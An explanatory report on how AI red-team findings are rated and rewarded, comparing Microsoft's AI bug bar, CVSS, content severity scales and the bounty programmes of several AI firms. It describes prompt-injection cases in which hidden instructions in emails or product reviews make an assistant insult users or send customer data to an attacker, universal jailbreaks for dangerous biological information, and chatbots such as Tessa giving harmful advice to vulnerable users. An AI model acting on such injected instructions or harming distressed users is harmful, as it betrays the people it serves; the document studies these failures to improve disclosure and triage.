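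Bullwinkel and colleagues use a language model to judge whether a reply contains hate speech, but rely on specialists to judge replies in fields such as medicine. The team has been writing guidelines for assessing replies to distressed users with Microsoft Research and experts in psychology, sociology and medicine. The guidelines describe scenarios, give examples of acceptable and risky replies, and sort the possible effects on the user by severity.

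The scoring rules in *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (2026) draw fine distinctions between harmful and acceptable replies. A chatbot may acknowledge a user's hopelessness but not agree that it is justified. Treating a crisis as ordinary distress counts as harmful only if the user has explicitly disclosed a crisis. A single harmful element makes the whole trial a failure, even if the chatbot also encouraged the user to talk to friends or family. Without these rules, a layperson might give a high score to a warm reply that agreed with everything the user said.

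Some advice is harmful because of who receives it. *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions* (2025) describes Tessa, a chatbot that the US National Eating Disorders Association launched to replace the human operators of its helpline. Tessa advised people seeking help with eating disorders to cut their calories sharply, and the association shut it down. A tester who knew nothing about eating disorders might have approved this advice as ordinary dieting tips.

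Even experts are judging the reply rather than its effect on the person. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a chatbot benchmark, measures behaviours that evidence links to later harm. It does not claim that a single bad reply injures anyone, and it says that measuring the harm itself would require observing users over time. A security tester who obtains private data has already demonstrated the damage, but for the distressed user, Bullwinkel and colleagues predict "possible" adverse effects on mental health and wellbeing.

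### Where the boundary is unclear

Researchers often place vulnerabilities under AI security and RAI harms under AI safety, a broad term that also covers accidents. They disagree about where the boundary lies.

Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025), in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, draw the line between safety and security by intent, much as Brundage and colleagues did, and place deliberate attacks under security. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, draws it by the direction of the harm, so that safety work stops a system from harming its surroundings and security work stops the surroundings from harming the system. *Not All Anquan Is the Same* (2026), a proposal about Chinese terminology, credits a concise version of this distinction to Bloomfield and Rushby, but adds that it is not a complete definition because a security event can become a safety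 accident. Microsoft's *New whitepaper outlines the taxonomy of failure modes in AI agents* (2025) draws the line by impact. Security failures compromise the system's confidentiality, integrity or availability, while safety failures often harm users or society, for example when a system serves some users worse than others.

Lin and colleagues treat a jailbreak that yields hate speech as a security matter because the user attacked the system on purpose. Microsoft's AI Red Team classes harmful content as a responsible-AI harm even when it takes a jailbreak to produce it. In Khlaaf's view, testers who only collect harmful outputs are doing safety work, and a security test would measure how well the model resists attack. Qi and colleagues argue that the guardrail is itself a critical property of the system, so breaking it is a security failure whatever the model then writes. They are answering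 the objection that jailbreaks hardly matter because the bomb-making advice they produce is naive and impractical. Their argument is a good reason to test guardrails before models know more dangerous things, but a weaker reason to worry about the hate speech itself, which the user asked for and could easily find elsewhere.

Suppose a stranger hides an instruction in an email, and the assistant that reads it insults its own user. This is a security failure on any of these definitions, because an outsider has changed what the system does. The insult also harms the user. Recording only the insult would be a mistake, because an attacker might use the same route to steal data. Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (2026) reports that, over a year of testing AI agents, instructions hidden in outside content were the most reliable way in. If testers record only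 the injection, engineers might stop the assistant from sending data to strangers but leave it able to abuse the user.

If the chatbot gives the same hateful answer to an innocent question, all these definitions classify the failure as a safety problem. Bullwinkel and colleagues think this is "probably worse" than the jailbreak, even if the text is identical. They do not argue the point at length, though they complain that most AI safety research assumes an attacker and overlooks accidental failures. The case for their view is that the innocent user did not want the answer and may not be prepared for it. The failure also takes no skill to trigger, so more people are likely to see it.

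This reasoning works best when the victim is the person reading the answer, as with hate speech or encouragement of self-harm. It is less convincing for dangerous knowledge. Someone who accidentally receives instructions for making a weapon will probably ignore them, while someone who worked to get them may intend to use them on other people. The qualification "probably" is important because Microsoft's team now tests for dangerous knowledge too.

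Intent can also be hard to establish. Qi and colleagues describe a grey area in which casual users provoke a system out of curiosity or for amusement, citing Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that failed in 2016. Testers know the actor's intent because they choose it, but someone investigating a real incident may have only the text of the conversation.

Where an organisation draws the line between security and safety can affect what it tests. Leal (2025), in *Security methods, safety goals*, notes that when the UK renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, it also removed bias and other social harms from the institute's scope. Leal, a researcher at the technology company TELUS Digital, prefers to treat adversarial testing as a security method that serves safety goals, and would judge it by how much harm it prevents. This approach suits tests for jailbreaks and hidden instructions,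 but not the gender-bias test, which involved no attack.

Microsoft's ontology avoids some of this dispute because it records the actor separately from the impact. A jailbreak for hate speech and the innocent question have the same harmful impact, but only the jailbreak has a hostile actor. A customer who accidentally saw someone else's invoices would be a benign actor, though the impact would be on security. A finding can also have several impacts, so testers can record both the insult and the loss of integrity that allowed it. They still have to decide how serious each impact is, and Microsoft rates security vulnerabilities and harmful content on different scales.

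## How the two kinds of finding are graded for severity

A red team often finds more problems than engineers can fix at once, so it needs to tell the engineers which ones matter most. For a security vulnerability, a severity rating mainly measures what access an attacker would gain or what damage they could do, and how easily. Microsoft and other companies publish tables of these ratings. Responsible-AI harms don't fit the tables well, and Microsoft's table for AI systems doesn't rate them.

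### Access, data and clicks

Microsoft's bug bar for Windows has four ratings: Critical, Important, Moderate and Low. Microsoft mostly rates a flaw Critical when it lets an attacker run code on someone else's computer over a network with little or no help from the victim. A typical example is a flaw that a worm could use to spread by itself. Reading a computer's files without permission is usually Important. If opening a picture crashes an app and restarting the app fixes it, the flaw is Low.

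Severity depends partly on how much the victim has to do, because an attack that has to wait for people to act spreads more slowly. Microsoft treats clicking a link in an email as ordinary behaviour. It counts typing in a web address or clicking through warnings as "extensive" interaction, which can lower a flaw's rating from Critical to Important.

For online services, Microsoft bases severity mostly on the data an attacker could reach. Payment and customer data are in the most sensitive of four classes, and published material in the least. The same type of flaw can therefore get any rating. Server-side request forgery, which Microsoft's AI Red Team found in the video service, is rated Critical if it exposes one customer's information to another, and Low if an attacker can use it only to learn which network ports are open.

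### Microsoft's bug bar for AI systems

Microsoft's bug bar for AI systems applies the same reasoning to attacks on models. Prompt injection is Critical if it lets an attacker take another user's data, or perform privileged actions on that user's behalf, without the user doing anything. It is Important if the user has to click at least once. In the example from Bullwinkel and colleagues, the scammer's email made an assistant show a malicious link. If the link stole data, the flaw would probably be Important, because the user still had to click. If the assistant sent the data out by itself, the flaw would be Critical.

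The ratings of other attacks also depend on what they expose. Copying a confidential model through its ordinary interface is Critical, while copying a public one is Low. Reconstructing a confidential training record is Important, but determining only whether a record was in the training data is Moderate. Getting a chatbot to reveal its system prompt is out of scope.

In its bug bar, Microsoft rates the severity of poisoning (tampering with a model or its data during training) by who sees the result. Poisoning is Critical if the model's output goes directly to other users and Low if only the attacker sees it. If an attacker poisoned an image generator so that it drew only men as bosses, the flaw would apparently be Critical. If the generator learned the same bias from ordinary photographs, customers would see the same pictures, but the bug bar would have no severity rating for them.

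### Where the ratings stop

The last prompt-injection row in Microsoft's severity table covers attackers who can influence what a model writes but cannot take data or perform actions. Its severity column contains the words "Content-related issue" instead of a rating. Microsoft assesses such issues separately, under its responsible-AI principles. As of June 2026, its page listed eleven kinds of content issue, including fairness, hate speech and self-harm, and marked them only as in or out of scope, "without severity ratings".

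Microsoft's earlier rules left harms out in other ways. Marshall, Parikh and colleagues (2019) wrote a supplement to the company's existing bug bar for a working group of Aether. The supplement follows the "Failure Modes in Machine Learning" taxonomy but omits its unintentional failures, covering only attacks that would lead to a security incident or a fix. One example comes close to an RAI harm, but it qualifies because the attack is deliberate. Trolls teach a moderation system to ban certain words, and the system then shuts out legitimate users whose names match them.

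Microsoft's *Updating our Vulnerability Severity Classification for AI Systems* announced the current bug bar in August 2023, the same month as the company's "umbrella term" post. At that time, the severity of a manipulated reply depended on who received it. If only the attacker saw the reply, the flaw was out of scope, and Microsoft asked researchers to report it to the product team as they would an ordinary bug. Severity was higher if other users saw the reply or if it affected decisions about them.

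Under the 2023 rules, if a stranger hid an instruction in an email and made the assistant insult its user, that would have counted as a rated vulnerability. The later version treats the insult by itself as a content issue and gives it no rating. The change makes the table more consistent, since every remaining rating for prompt injection now describes lost data or unauthorised actions. But a demonstrated way into the assistant can lose its rating because the tester used it for something offensive. A tester who wants engineers to treat the route as urgent has to show that it can also expose data.

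Red Hat, which sells open-source software to businesses, separates the two kinds of finding more sharply. It rates AI flaws from Low to Critical, and its two highest ratings cover nearly the same cases as Microsoft's. It calls unexpected behaviour an "AI safety" issue if the behaviour does not affect confidentiality, integrity or availability and falls outside the model's documented purpose. Red Hat associates this category with harmful content and does not classify these issues as security vulnerabilities, so they get no rating.

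The two companies differ more over poisoning. Red Hat rates poisoning Low when it leads a model to generate wrong or malicious output, whereas Microsoft rates it Critical if other users see such output. So even security ratings depend partly on what a company considers damage.

### What CVSS does with a hateful reply

Bug bars vary between companies, but the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) gives the industry a common scale from 0 to 10. FIRST, the non-profit that owns CVSS, publishes the formula. In version 3.1, the person scoring a vulnerability answers a set of questions, and each answer has a fixed value.

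| Question | Answers and values |
|---|---|
| From where can the attacker reach the flaw? (AV) | Across a network 0.85; from a neighbouring network 0.62; on the machine 0.55; by touching the machine 0.20 |
| Does success depend on conditions outside the attacker's control? (AC) | No 0.77; yes 0.44 |
| What privileges does the attacker need beforehand? (PR) | None 0.85; an ordinary user's 0.62; an administrator's 0.27 |
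| Does another user have to do something? (UI) | No 0.85; yes 0.62 |
| How much confidentiality (C), integrity (I) and availability (A) does the system lose? | For each: none 0; low 0.22; high 0.56 |

The base score combines the damage and the ease of the attack:

- Impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − C) × (1 − I) × (1 − A)]
- Exploitability = 8.22 × AV × AC × PR × UI
- Base score = impact + exploitability, up to a maximum of 10 and rounded up to one decimal place. If impact is 0, the score is 0.

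These equations apply when a flaw damages only what one security authority controls. If the damage extends to something another authority controls, slightly different equations give a higher score. Scores from 0.1 to 3.9 are Low, 4.0 to 6.9 Medium, 7.0 to 8.9 High, and 9.0 to 10.0 Critical.

Suppose anyone on the internet can get a company's chatbot to write hate speech whenever they like, without an account or anyone's help. These conditions put exploitability at its maximum of 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85, or about 3.89. But the chatbot has revealed no private data, altered no records and kept running, so the impact is 0 and the overall score is 0.0.

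A scorer who finds this absurd might count the hateful reply as a low loss of integrity. FIRST describes integrity as "the trustworthiness and veracity of information", and people may well trust a chatbot less after it writes hate speech. Impact is then 6.42 × 0.22, or about 1.41. Adding exploitability gives 5.299, which rounds up to 5.3, a Medium score.

The argument for 5.3 is fairly weak. FIRST's definition of a low integrity loss concerns the modification of data, and the chatbot has written a new sentence without changing anything it stores. FIRST also tells scorers to measure damage to the "impacted component", which could be an application, a device or a network resource. The person who reads the reply is none of these. A scorer can still defend several answers, or at least attempt to:

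| How the scorer treats the hateful reply | Score | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| No loss of integrity | 0.0 | None |
| Low loss, and the attack succeeds only under conditions the attacker can't control | 3.7 | Low |
| Low loss, and the attack succeeds reliably | 5.3 | Medium |
| High loss, and the attack succeeds reliably | 7.5 | High |

The reply text is the same in every row, so a published score would mostly reflect how the scorer interpreted integrity. It would not distinguish a crude insult from a call for violence unless the scorer decided that one damaged integrity more than the other.

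CVSS also has no setting for a benign user, because its questions are about an attacker. If a customer asked an innocent question and got the hateful reply, a scorer might treat the question as an action by another user. That would lower the score from 5.3 to 4.3, even though Bullwinkel and colleagues consider the innocent case "probably worse" than the jailbreak.

In practice the 0.0 would probably never appear. The US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) publishes scores for entries in the CVE list, a public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. According to NVD's *Vulnerability Metrics*, a flaw with no effect on confidentiality, integrity or availability should not have an entry at all, so even a carefully documented case of a chatbot encouraging self-harm has no place in the catalogue. By contrast, when a vendor announces a vulnerability without giving details, NVD's analysts assume the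 worst and give it the maximum score of 10.0.

CVSS works much better on AI products when the problem is access. A flaw in Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service let an attacker gain privileges they shouldn't have had. Microsoft scored it 10.0, according to a record published by CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response centre. An attacker could exploit it over a network without an account or anyone's help, with high losses of confidentiality and integrity beyond the vulnerable component. The CVSS equations for that wider damage give about 10.4, but scores are capped at 10.

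### Attempts to bring people into CVSS

Security specialists noticed well before chatbots that CVSS leaves out harm to people. FIRST lists "life or property threatened" among the factors that CVSS doesn't cover and that organisations can consider separately when they decide what to fix. When version 3.1 came out, SecurityWeek reported that specialists in healthcare and industrial systems had long complained that the scores could mislead. That version let industries add their own measures, including ones for safety and privacy, alongside the official score.

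CVSS version 4.0 added a safety measure. CERT/CC's *Safety* defines it as covering potential harm to people or the environment, and its main values are "present" and "negligible". According to SecurityWeek, FIRST introduced it with industrial systems and connected devices in mind. It appears both among the supplemental measures and among those that an organisation sets for its own environment. The supplemental measures do not change the score, according to the security company Tarlogic. The safety measure might help a hospital assess a flaw in an infusion pump, but it would do little for a chatbot that writes hate speech, because a CVSS score still begins with a vulnerability.

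### What a content severity scale ranks

Companies that filter harmful content use a different kind of scale. In May 2023 Microsoft announced Azure AI Content Safety, a service that detects harmful text and images and assigns them severity scores. Microsoft's *Public Preview* (2023) said the scores would let businesses "limit and prioritize what content moderators need to review". The scale therefore comes from content moderation, and its first purpose was to prioritize posts for review.

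The current version has four categories: hate and fairness, sexual content, violence and self-harm. Microsoft grades text and images in each category as safe, low, medium or high. In the hate category, a stereotype is low, an insult that dehumanises a group is medium, and a call for violence against a group is high. Customers choose the level at which the filter starts to act. The default for text models in Azure's catalogue is medium.

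The grades describe how extreme content is, which is useful for filtering but only loosely related to the damage the content does. For images, the low level of the hate category includes stereotyping and discrimination in employment as well as pictures of a campaign against hate speech. Moderators may have reason to review both, but only the stereotypes are harmful.

The difference can matter more for self-harm. Microsoft's example of low-severity text is a person who describes thoughts of self-harm after a friend's suicide and asks for advice. Low is a reasonable rating for the words, and blocking the message would be cruel, but someone deciding which conversation needs a careful reply would put this one near the top. Instructions for drastic weight loss are also rated low. The advice that Tessa, the eating disorder chatbot, gave to people seeking help would probably have been rated low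 at most, and the default filter would have let it through.

The scale doesn't account for who asked for the content, who received it or how often the system produces it. The four categories also leave out misinformation and data theft. If a chatbot politely gives a stranger another customer's bank details, the scale rates the reply as safe. The grades come from an automated classifier that Microsoft trained and tested in eight languages, so they may be less reliable in others. These limits are justifiable in a filter, which has to judge each message quickly, but they make the scale a poor guide to which of a product's faults to fix first.

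### One chatbot and three findings

For example, a red team might test a shop's chatbot, which answers questions about orders and designs greeting cards, and report three findings. A hidden instruction in a product review makes the chatbot send other customers' order histories to an attacker, without anyone clicking anything. In a long conversation with a customer in distress, the chatbot encourages self-harm. When customers ask for a card for their boss, 45 out of 50 pictures show a man.

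| Finding | Microsoft's AI bug bar | CVSS 3.1 | Content severity scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of order histories | Critical | 7.5 (High) | Safe |
| Encouragement of self-harm | No rating | 0.0 | Medium or high |
| Biased pictures | No rating | 0.0 | Safe or low |

The CVSS score for the theft assumes a high loss of confidentiality, no other losses and the easiest exploit settings.

The theft ranks first in the security ratings, but the other two findings tie. Engineers who used only the bug bar would therefore have no reason to deal with the self-harm reply before the pictures. Rating both as low integrity impact would not break the tie, because with the same exploit settings both would score 5.3.

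On the content scale, the self-harm reply ranks highest and the theft ranks lowest, because an order history contains nothing offensive. The scale also misses most of what is wrong with the pictures. A classifier that scores each card separately would probably rate an ordinary man in an office as safe, or as low severity if the picture counts as a stereotype. It cannot detect that 45 of the 50 cards show men.

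Comparing the two scales doesn't show which finding should rank higher. Both use words such as "low" and "high", but Critical on the bug bar means that an attacker can take data without help, while high on the content scale means that the text is extreme. Nobody has established how much extreme text is as bad as a stolen order history.

To compare the findings, the shop needs to know roughly how many people each one affects and how badly. Suppose the chatbot has a million conversations a month, one in a thousand involves a customer in distress, and 2% of those customers get the harmful reply. Then 20 people a month could come to serious harm. The theft affects nobody until an attacker discovers the flaw, and then it might affect every customer. The biased pictures affect many more people, though each only slightly. Reasonable managers might fix the self-harm reply or the theft first, but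 either choice would rely on estimates that neither scale includes.

### Should harms have ratings?

There is a good case for leaving responsible-AI findings unrated. An unrated finding can still reach people who know what to do with it, and at Microsoft a separate team measures how serious the harms are. A Critical rating gets security staff to act at once because they broadly agree on what it means. Two testers can usually agree on whether private data got out, but they may not agree on whether a joke about a religion is worse than a stereotype about women. A company that published a ranking of the two would be making a moral judgement on its customers' behalf. The same reply can also be harmless to one person and dangerous to another, so a fixed grade for each kind of harm would often be wrong. CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates the handling of vulnerabilities,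 considers emotional and psychological wellbeing part of safety, but it writes in *Safety Impact* that weighing fine differences between physical, economic and psychological harm is "probably not possible".

CERT/CC nevertheless grades them coarsely. Its scale for vulnerabilities has four levels, each with examples of several kinds of harm, and a vulnerability reaches a level if any one kind of harm is serious enough. The lowest level includes emotional harm that sends several people to therapy, the next includes bankruptcy for several people, and the third includes a death. On this scale, a chatbot flaw that led to a customer's death would rank above a theft that bankrupted several others. A tester would have to predict such a death, which is much harder than showing that data got out. Still, the scale shows that people can roughly rank different kinds of harm without measuring them precisely.

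Security scores also depend more on judgement than readers might assume from their decimal places. To produce CVSS 3.1, FIRST's working group assigned severity levels to real vulnerabilities, then worked with Deloitte & Touche to adjust the formula until its scores fell within half a point of those levels. A company could calibrate a harm scale against real cases in the same way, although its experts would probably disagree more. Subjectivity is therefore a better reason to use broad levels and wide tolerances than to have no levels.

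The practical argument for severity ratings is that they bring attention to findings. For online services, Microsoft promises always to prioritise fixing Important and Critical vulnerabilities, which excludes any finding without a severity rating. Its AI bounty programme, which pays outsiders for reporting flaws, required one of those two ratings under its late 2024 rules. When a harm is only marked as in scope, engineers know that it is the company's problem, but not whether it can wait. If a chatbot encouraging self-harm and a chatbot drawing too many male bosses are both just marked in scope, somebody still has to rank them, and outsiders cannot see how.

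The objections to severity ratings apply more strongly to a single table for all findings than to a separate rating for harms based partly on who is affected and how often. Microsoft's guidelines for replies to distressed users already sort possible effects by severity, so its testers can make such distinctions in at least one difficult area.

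## Bug bounties and attempts at a shared scale

The lack of a severity rating affects outsiders when they seek payment for a finding. Many companies run bug bounties, in which they publish rules for testing their products and pay people who report flaws. The payment usually depends on severity, so a company with no rating for a kind of finding normally has no set payment for it.

### How Microsoft turns severity into money

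Under Microsoft's *Copilot Bounty Program*, whose rules the company last revised in April 2026, an outsider can earn from $250 to $30,000. The amount depends on the type of vulnerability, its severity and the quality of the report. The best reports earn these amounts:

| Type of vulnerability | Critical | Important | Moderate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code injection | $30,000 | $20,000 | $5,000 |
| Server-side request forgery | $20,000 | $10,000 | $3,000 |
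| Information disclosure | $12,000 | $6,000 | $2,000 |
| Inference manipulation, which includes prompt injection | $8,000 | $4,000 | $1,000 |

Microsoft pays nothing for a finding it rates Low. If a hidden instruction made Copilot send other people's data to an attacker without the user clicking anything, the finder could earn up to $8,000, or $12,000 if Microsoft also classified it as information disclosure.

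Microsoft typically gives no award for reports of content issues, such as an AI reply that encourages self-harm, however good the report. A researcher can still submit one through the same portal by choosing "AI derived harm" as the impact. To decide whether the issue is in scope, Microsoft considers how deep the reply went, whether the information was already available and how the user was interacting with the system. Those factors would be a reasonable start for a severity rating, but Microsoft uses them only to decide whether to investigate.

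The main changes since the start of 2025 concern vulnerabilities. In February 2025 Microsoft began paying for vulnerabilities rated Moderate. It announced that month's changes in *Exciting updates to the Copilot (AI) Bounty Program* (2025), saying it wanted to encourage wider participation. In September 2025 it removed model manipulation, the category that had covered poisoning, from the award table to match its bug bar. As a result, there is no longer a published award for the Critical rating that poisoning could get in earlier versions of the bug bar.

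### Why a harmful reply is hard to price

Suppose a chatbot gives a harmful reply to 2% of prompts of a certain kind, and its maker pays $250 for each one reported. A tester whose script sends 10,000 such prompts would collect about 200 harmful replies and could claim $50,000, though the company might learn nothing new after the first one. Bug bounties usually prevent this by paying once for each underlying cause. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, includes this rule in the public bounty policy it published in May 2026. The rule works when engineers can trace several reports to the same piece of code. With a language model, they often can't tell whether 200 harmful replies come from one weakness or many.

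The company also has to confirm a report before it pays. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors*, collected the reasons that companies give for excluding AI findings. The most common were that the finding had no demonstrable impact (eight cases) and that the model was behaving as expected (seven). In five cases, the company objected that nobody could reproduce the problem reliably. All three objections apply more often to a harmful reply than to stolen data.

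Another reason Google gives for excluding jailbreaks is that a jailbreak only "impacts a user's own session". This is a fair point when someone tricks a chatbot into swearing at him, but not when a chatbot encourages a distressed customer to self-harm, because the harm happens in that customer's own session.

### What Google, OpenAI and Anthropic pay for

Google used to cover AI products in a programme for abuse of its services. Its *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* already excluded harmful answers that were available online. In October 2025 the company moved AI issues to a dedicated programme with a single set of rules for abuse and security. In *How we’re securing the AI frontier*, Kotsovinos and Flynn (2025) asked people to report content concerns through each product's feedback function instead of the programme. They explained that this records the user's context and the model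 version, which Google's safety teams need to diagnose the behaviour and retrain the model.

SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* quotes Google's view that a reward programme is not "the right format for addressing content-related issues". Google pays up to $20,000 for an attack that changes a victim's account or data in one of its main products, and up to $15,000 for the theft of sensitive data. Jailbreaks and prompt injections do not qualify on their own, but using one to steal sensitive data apparently would, because the programme covers data theft.

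The technical argument for the feedback function is good, but the function suits some harms better than others. A user can flag one hateful reply, but the function is harder to use for the biased image generator, because its bias shows only when someone counts many pictures. Testers also have less reason to do that counting if nobody pays for it. Google had paid over $430,000 for AI-related reports by October 2025, compared with over $17 million in awards across all its programmes in 2025 alone, according to its *VRP 2025 Year in Review*.

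OpenAI has moved further than Google towards paying for safety findings. Piao and colleagues quote its earlier position that problems with models do not suit bug bounties because they are "not standalone vulnerabilities that can be fixed directly". In March 2026 it opened a public Safety Bug Bounty for abuse and safety risks that don't meet the criteria for a security vulnerability (OpenAI, 2026). The safety and security bounty teams assess the reports together and can move them between the two programmes.

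Most issues OpenAI lists as in scope are still close to security. They include hidden instructions that hijack a user's AI agent, leaks of proprietary information, and ways around account restrictions. To qualify, a hijacking attack must work at least half the time, which makes reports easier to check but excludes some dangerous attacks. If a malicious email succeeded only 20% of the time, an attacker who sent ten would have an 89% chance of at least one success, assuming the attempts are independent.

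OpenAI's bug bounty excludes general jailbreaks, such as those that produce rude language. OpenAI may reward other flaws case by case if they lead directly to user harm and have "actionable, discrete remediation steps". A chatbot that encourages self-harm would meet the first condition but might fail the second, because engineers can rarely remove such behaviour with a single fix.

OpenAI and Anthropic do pay for one kind of jailbreak, the universal jailbreak, which gets a model to break its rules across a wide range of questions. In 2025 OpenAI ran two campaigns to find universal jailbreaks that would extract dangerous biological or chemical information, the *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025) in July and the *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025) in September. In the second, a tester had to find a single prompt that would get the model to answer all ten questions in a set. In July 2026 OpenAI (2026) turned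 its biological bounty into an ongoing private programme and raised the reward for a universal jailbreak from $25,000 to $50,000.

Anthropic's payments have also risen. An early, invitation-only version of its model safety bounty paid up to $15,000 for universal jailbreaks in high-risk areas such as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The maximum was $25,000 for a 2025 test on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, according to *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*. By March 2026 it was $35,000, but only for biological threats, according to *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026). Anthropic gives accepted testers a list of harmful questions and pays on a sliding scale, using an internal rubric for how detailed and accurate the answers are. People outside the programme can report such jailbreaks through a form in Anthropic's *Public Vulnerability Reporting* (2026).

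Anthropic's general bounty covers infrastructure and code. In May 2026 Anthropic (2026) closed an older programme for reporting vulnerabilities and directed researchers to the paid public bounty, which gave them a better way to report security findings. The policy for that bounty excludes jailbreaks, harmful content and hallucinations, and asks people to email those reports to a separate address.

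Companies can pay bounties for universal jailbreaks because they have removed most of what makes harmful replies hard to price. They choose the harm and the questions beforehand, and a technique that works on all ten questions clearly counts as one finding. The potential damage is also large enough to justify grading the answers. This method would be harder to extend to bias or to replies that hurt a distressed user, where there may be no technique to reward. A company could still write a fixed set of test conversations for such harms and pay for new kinds of failure, but it would have to decide what counts as new.

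### What 264 AI vendors accept

Piao and colleagues checked whether the large companies' rules were typical. They compiled 264 vendors from the lists of AI products that Gartner, a market research company, publishes in nine categories. They then searched bounty platforms, the web and the vendors' own sites for vulnerability reporting policies. They found policy documents for 168 vendors and no reporting channel for the other 96 (36%). Only 48 vendors (18%) explicitly mentioned AI vulnerabilities.

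They divided the passages about AI into 422 units, each with one complete idea. Two of them separately coded a random sample of 100 units. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.816, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. That is high, although the first author then coded the remaining units alone. The researchers also counted how often the policies placed each type of problem in or out of scope:

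| Type of problem | In scope | Out of scope |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised data access | 9 | 0 |
| Model extraction | 9 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination | 1 | 6 |

Among the small number of policies that mentioned each issue, 45% put harmful output in scope, 27% jailbreaking and 14% hallucination. Only ten of the 264 vendors, fewer than 4%, expressly invited reports of harmful output. A vendor whose policy does not mention it may still accept AI findings under general terms written before the company had AI products.

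The figures also depend on how a policy describes a problem. Vendors nearly always accepted problems defined by a security goal, such as keeping one customer's data from another, but often excluded problems named after a method, such as jailbreaking. A jailbreak that exposed customer data could fit either description, so a researcher reporting one would do well to describe the data exposure first.

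Eight vendors excluded AI issues from their bug bounty programmes but offered another way to report them without payment, such as a form or an email address. A few companies, however, offered rewards for reports of harms. Piao and colleagues found that some policy changes in 2024 introduced rewards for specific issues such as bias, and the travel site Skyscanner gave researchers an example query for testing bias. Companies can therefore set rewards for these findings, at least for a narrow product whose maker knows what it should do.

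Piao and colleagues compared the policies with 320 incidents involving the vendors in their sample, taken from a public database of AI failures. Discrimination and toxicity accounted for 26% of the incidents and misinformation for 15%, while the policies concentrated on technical attacks. The researchers see a possible mismatch, but the database relies heavily on press reports and public submissions, which are more likely to cover a chatbot's racist output than a security flaw that a company may fix quietly. The comparison suggests that vendors neglect harms the public notices, but it doesn't establish that such harms are more common or more serious than vulnerabilities.

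Piao and colleagues also consider the case for leaving harms out. A spell-checker will correct the spelling in an abusive letter, and nobody could submit that as a bug. On this view, AI is new mainly because people expect its makers to prevent harm. The comparison works for a user who asks for abuse and gets it, but less well for a chatbot that insults someone who asked an innocent question, since a spell-checker doesn't add insults.

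The study covers policies up to August 2025, so it predates Google's separate AI programme and OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty. It also leaves out the many smaller firms that simply put a chatbot on their website. The study's preliminary look at such firms suggests that their policies do not yet address AI findings.

### Scoring harms by outcome

*Beyond CVSS* (Barlow, 2026) proposes a separate scale for safety findings. Barlow writes for Intigriti, which runs bug bounties for other organizations, so the proposal is partly an advertisement. She would keep CVSS for attacks on an AI system's data and functions. For harmful or misleading output, each customer would agree on its own severity table with Intigriti. The rating would depend on the category of harm, the audience, the exposure in real use and the worst case the customer fears. Barlow would also reward how reliably the harm recurs, and would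 give no extra credit for a clever jailbreak.

Her example is a model that writes hateful language on demand, which she thinks CVSS can't meaningfully rate. An outcome-based table would rate the same words as much more severe in marketing for a children's book than on a company's internal page. An organization that named self-harm among its worst cases could put a chatbot's encouragement of self-harm at the top of its table.

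Intigriti says it already uses such tables with customers. It has published neither a table nor any results, so outsiders can't check whether two assessors would give the same finding the same rating. The proposal also measures harm largely from the customer's side. Barlow mentions harm to users, but she describes Intigriti's table as reflecting what a finding would have cost the customer. If a chatbot gave dangerous diet advice to people who never complained, the cost to the company might be small. Giving every customer its own table may be sensible for deciding what to fix, but it doesn't provide a shared scale, because a High at one company would not mean the same as a High at another.

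Companies might keep more of the benefit of a shared scale if they used the same method but set their own values. According to Piao and colleagues, Google published separate assessments of impact and probability for AI findings. If harms were assessed this way, the self-harm reply would have a high impact and a low probability per conversation, while the biased pictures would have a low impact each and a high probability. Companies that disagreed could then see whether they differed on impact or probability. However, Google now sends content concerns to its feedback function, so its reward programme is not testing this approach on them.

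OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, has worked on both categories and scores. Its list of the ten main risks for applications built on language models contains no severity ratings. Piao and colleagues report that the bounty platforms HackerOne and Bugcrowd have added the list to the categories researchers can choose from when they submit a report. The list's entry for prompt injection covers a theft carried out through a hidden instruction, but there is no obvious entry for a reply that encourages self-harm.

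OWASP's AI Vulnerability Scoring System builds on CVSS and adds factors such as how independently an AI agent acts. Those factors help distinguish a hijacked agent that can make payments from a hijacked chatbot that can only produce text. They are less useful for scoring a harmful reply, because the harm depends mostly on who reads it.

### Reporting flaws that are not vulnerabilities

Other researchers have focused on how people report problems. In coordinated disclosure, a normal practice in security, the finder tells the company privately and gives it time to fix the flaw before publishing. Piao and colleagues cite a 2024 proposal by Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee to extend coordinated disclosure of AI flaws beyond security vulnerabilities to problems such as bias and misuse. Under such a system, someone who found that an image generator drew nearly all bosses as men could report it as a flaw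 without first showing that it exposed data. A severity rating would still help the company decide what to fix first, but a report would no longer depend on having one.

Piao and colleagues also mention calls for standard reports, legal protection for researchers and a way to pass reports along the supply chain. Microsoft's bounty rules show why the last might be necessary. Microsoft tells researchers to report vulnerabilities in OpenAI's models directly to OpenAI, but a researcher who gets a harmful reply from Copilot may be unable to tell whether the model or Microsoft's software around it is at fault. If the company that received the report passed it on, the researcher would not have to guess.

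Legal protection is usually a safe harbour, a company's promise not to sue people who test its products in good faith. Among the policies that mentioned AI, 67% had one, compared with 18% of the others. Someone who probes a chatbot for bias at a company without such a promise may therefore take a legal risk without being paid for the finding.

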